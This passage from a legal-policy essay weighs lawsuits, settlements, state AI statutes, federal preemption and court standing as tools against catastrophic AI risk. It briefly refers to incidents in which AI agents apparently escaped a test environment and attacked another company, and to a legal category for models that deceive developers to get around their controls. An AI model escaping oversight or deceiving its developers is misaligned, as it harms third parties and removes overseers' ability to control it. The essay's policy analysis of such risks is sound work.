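Lytton's argument is currently the more convincing one for AI because outsiders know so little about how developers test their models. It supports suits that seek records and reporting duties much more than it supports having a judge set a capability limit for a whole industry.

### Statutes and the White House accord

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, partly because how much the threat of damages deters a developer depends on the developer's own estimate of the danger. The company that most underestimates the danger of its model will feel the least pressure, and may release it first. A statute can require the same precautions whatever the company believes.

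California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model before releasing it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes similar duties. Illinois legislators have taken up the subject in SB 315. The White House accord of September 2026, by contrast, is voluntary and, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

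| Route | Companies covered | Does it apply before harm? | Who checks | How the terms change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order or settlement | The defendant or the signers | It governs future conduct, but usually starts with a past violation | The judge or the other party, sometimes with a monitor | By agreement or a judge's decision, possibly after years of dispute |
| SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on the largest | Yes | The attorney general; a state emergency office receives incident reports | The legislature amends it, with yearly advice from a state agency |
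| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Yes, from January 2027 | A new office in the state's financial regulator | The office can write rules within the limits of the Act |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Yes, if the signers keep to it | An outside auditor | The signers can abandon it |

The statutes have a clear advantage in coverage. They address OpenAI's complaint about being singled out, and they apply to developers that nobody has yet caught doing anything wrong. But their definitions can go out of date. Ball points out that several rules based on the computing power used in training would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier and work through a problem at length before answering. He would instead regulate the company, including its internal models and research practices. SB 53's revenue test goes partway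 towards this.

A statute can also miss an incident that general law covers. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no one has reported either from the Hugging Face attack. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if this shows a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI and the state could disagree about whether the attack met that test. California's nuisance claim does not depend on either definition.

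Passing a statute is difficult too. Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to it. The administration that stopped the bill later negotiated the voluntary accord. Nobody can enforce the accord directly, though a company that falsely advertised its compliance might face a deception claim under consumer protection law.

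### How developers use courts to remove obligations

Developers can also sue to overturn a safety law. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has challenged laws in at least three states, with different results in each.

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs and housing. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that the law would force it to retrain or constrain Grok to fit the state's views on fairness, and that Colorado was regulating companies far outside its borders, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The U.S. Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, objecting that the law made companies guard against unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination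 that promotes diversity, according to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*.

Colorado's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement on April 27. Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and the governor signed it on May 14, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026). The new law drops the duty of reasonable care. Developers mainly have to tell their business customers what a system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and what its limits are. People who receive an adverse decision can ask for human review, as Colorado Politics' *Updated AI regulation bill clears Colorado House and Senate* (2026) reports.

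No judge decided whether the original law was constitutional. xAI's suit added to pressure on legislators, who had already delayed the law once and had heard complaints from businesses since 2024. But the case shows that a company may not need to win to remove a duty. The replacement law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's pending challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it, as the privacy group EPIC points out in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

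xAI has done less well in California, where AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He thought it probably regulated commercial speech, because the summaries help people choose between competing models, according to Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). xAI also said that the summaries would expose trade secrets, but it described the danger only in general terms. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published theirs, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

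A separate ruling from the same court may matter more for SB 53. In November the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked a requirement to report climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A list of training data resembles the emissions figures, but an assessment of how a model might cause a catastrophe looks more like the risk report. A developer could therefore use this ruling to attack the most useful parts of SB 53.

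Minnesota's is the only one of these laws that a court has blocked. It bans AI tools that let users create realistic nude images of identifiable people, and legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The Justice Department backed xAI's challenge, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). A trial judge refused an injunction in September, partly because xAI had waited almost three months before suing. On October 2 an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (MPR News, 2026). Near-unanimous legislative support therefore does not protect a safety law from a First Amendment challenge.

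A settlement is less vulnerable to free-speech challenges because a company can agree to limits that a state could not impose, as the tobacco companies did. Anthropic would have a much weaker free-speech argument against a guardrail it had promised to keep than xAI has against a statute it never accepted.

### Preemption by the federal government

The Justice Department's interventions follow Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It cannot cancel a state law by itself. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, normally requires an act of Congress or a rule that Congress has authorised an agency to make.

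In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, the FTC argued that federal law already preempts state laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is probably right that a policy statement alone would not bind a court, but a developer could still cite it in its defence.

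Congress has so far declined to act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A House draft from June 2026 would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter opposing the draft, 203 state legislators warned that technology companies would use such a preemption clause to get state measures struck down in court.

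The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan proposed making the federal law a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would remain in force. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by December 1, but Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January, according to Lau and colleagues.

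Industry groups want one set of rules because conflicting state laws are expensive, especially for small companies. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, gives the example of laws that require age checks but restrict the personal data needed for those checks. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, replied at the same event that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A minimum standard would address Fiefia's objection better than Schruers's, since companies could still face different, stricter rules.

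Preemption could affect lawsuits as well as statutes. The bill as introduced would preserve generally applicable law, so the negligence, consumer and nuisance claims against OpenAI should survive. But a developer might argue that an injunction requiring outside audits amounts to a new obligation that the bill would preempt. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal law barring state "requirements" for certain medical devices also barred some suits for damages.

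A promise would be harder for federal law to preempt than an order. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a cigarette case, four justices reasoned that a duty under an express warranty comes from the company that gave the warranty, not from the state. A developer's settlement might escape preemption on similar grounds, though the result would depend on how Congress worded the law.

### Whether courts can address catastrophes that have not happened

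In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The trial judge dismissed the case. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal because a speculative fear of future harm did not give the remaining plaintiff standing, the right to bring a case, so the judges did not have to decide whether the collider was dangerous.

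Someone who sues a developer in federal court over a possible AI catastrophe would have trouble showing an injury that has happened or is imminent, which federal courts require. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a challenge to government surveillance because the feared injury depended on a series of events that might never occur. An AI catastrophe would typically also depend on a series of events: a developer builds a dangerous model, its safeguards fail, and the model or a criminal does enormous damage before anyone can stop it.

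Standing is less of a barrier for a state. The federal standing rule does not bind state courts, and an attorney general does not need an injured client. The state still has to prove that the danger is real, which is hard when nobody has seen the harm and the defendant holds the best evidence.

Courts have occasionally acted before a disaster. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order to close a chemical waste site above an abandoned coal mine and remove the waste. During the 104-day trial, experts had testified that the ground could sink and release the waste, and that some of the chemicals could explode. The court found that a serious accident was highly probable, and few predictions about AI could meet that standard. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but suggested that a lower probability should be enough when the possible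 harm is severe.

Ryan's approach would help AI plaintiffs a great deal, but if the harm is human extinction, it seems to justify an injunction even when the probability is extremely small. Under this approach, the men who sued over the collider would have had a good case. A court using it would need some evidence for the probability itself.

The best reply to the problem of proof is that near misses now supply some of the evidence. The Hugging Face attack had a real victim, the agents left logs, and OpenAI can no longer call an escape unforeseeable.

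Near misses are much less useful for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose each of 80 losses of control had the same independent chance of becoming a catastrophe. Because none did, a statistician could say with 95 percent confidence that the chance was below about 3.7 percent per incident. At 3.7 percent, another 80 incidents would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one catastrophe. At one in a million, they would have less than a 0.01 percent chance. The record is consistent with both rates, so experts hired by opposing sides could accept the same facts and reach opposite conclusions.

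A judge may not need that estimate. If a test environment has already let agents attack another company, the state can ask for repairs because of that harm, and the same repairs would reduce the chance of something worse. This is the strongest basis for using courts against catastrophic risk, but it works only if the attack and the feared disaster share a cause, which is plausible for agents that escape from tests.

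Other catastrophes might come without a useful warning. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, outsiders might notice nothing before the attack. The developer's own tests could reveal the danger earlier, but a company that fears lawsuits has a reason not to run them. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate and record such risks, or treat a company's records as evidence that it took care. A court can't easily create that protection in a single case.

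Legislatures do not always act in time either. Congress required drug companies to show that their products were safe only after an untested solvent had killed more than 100 people in 1937 (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026, *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*). But California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act before any AI catastrophe. SB 53 requires the developers it covers to plan for a biological attack that has never happened. A plaintiff who asked a judge to order the same plan would first have to show why a court should hear the case before any attack had occurred.
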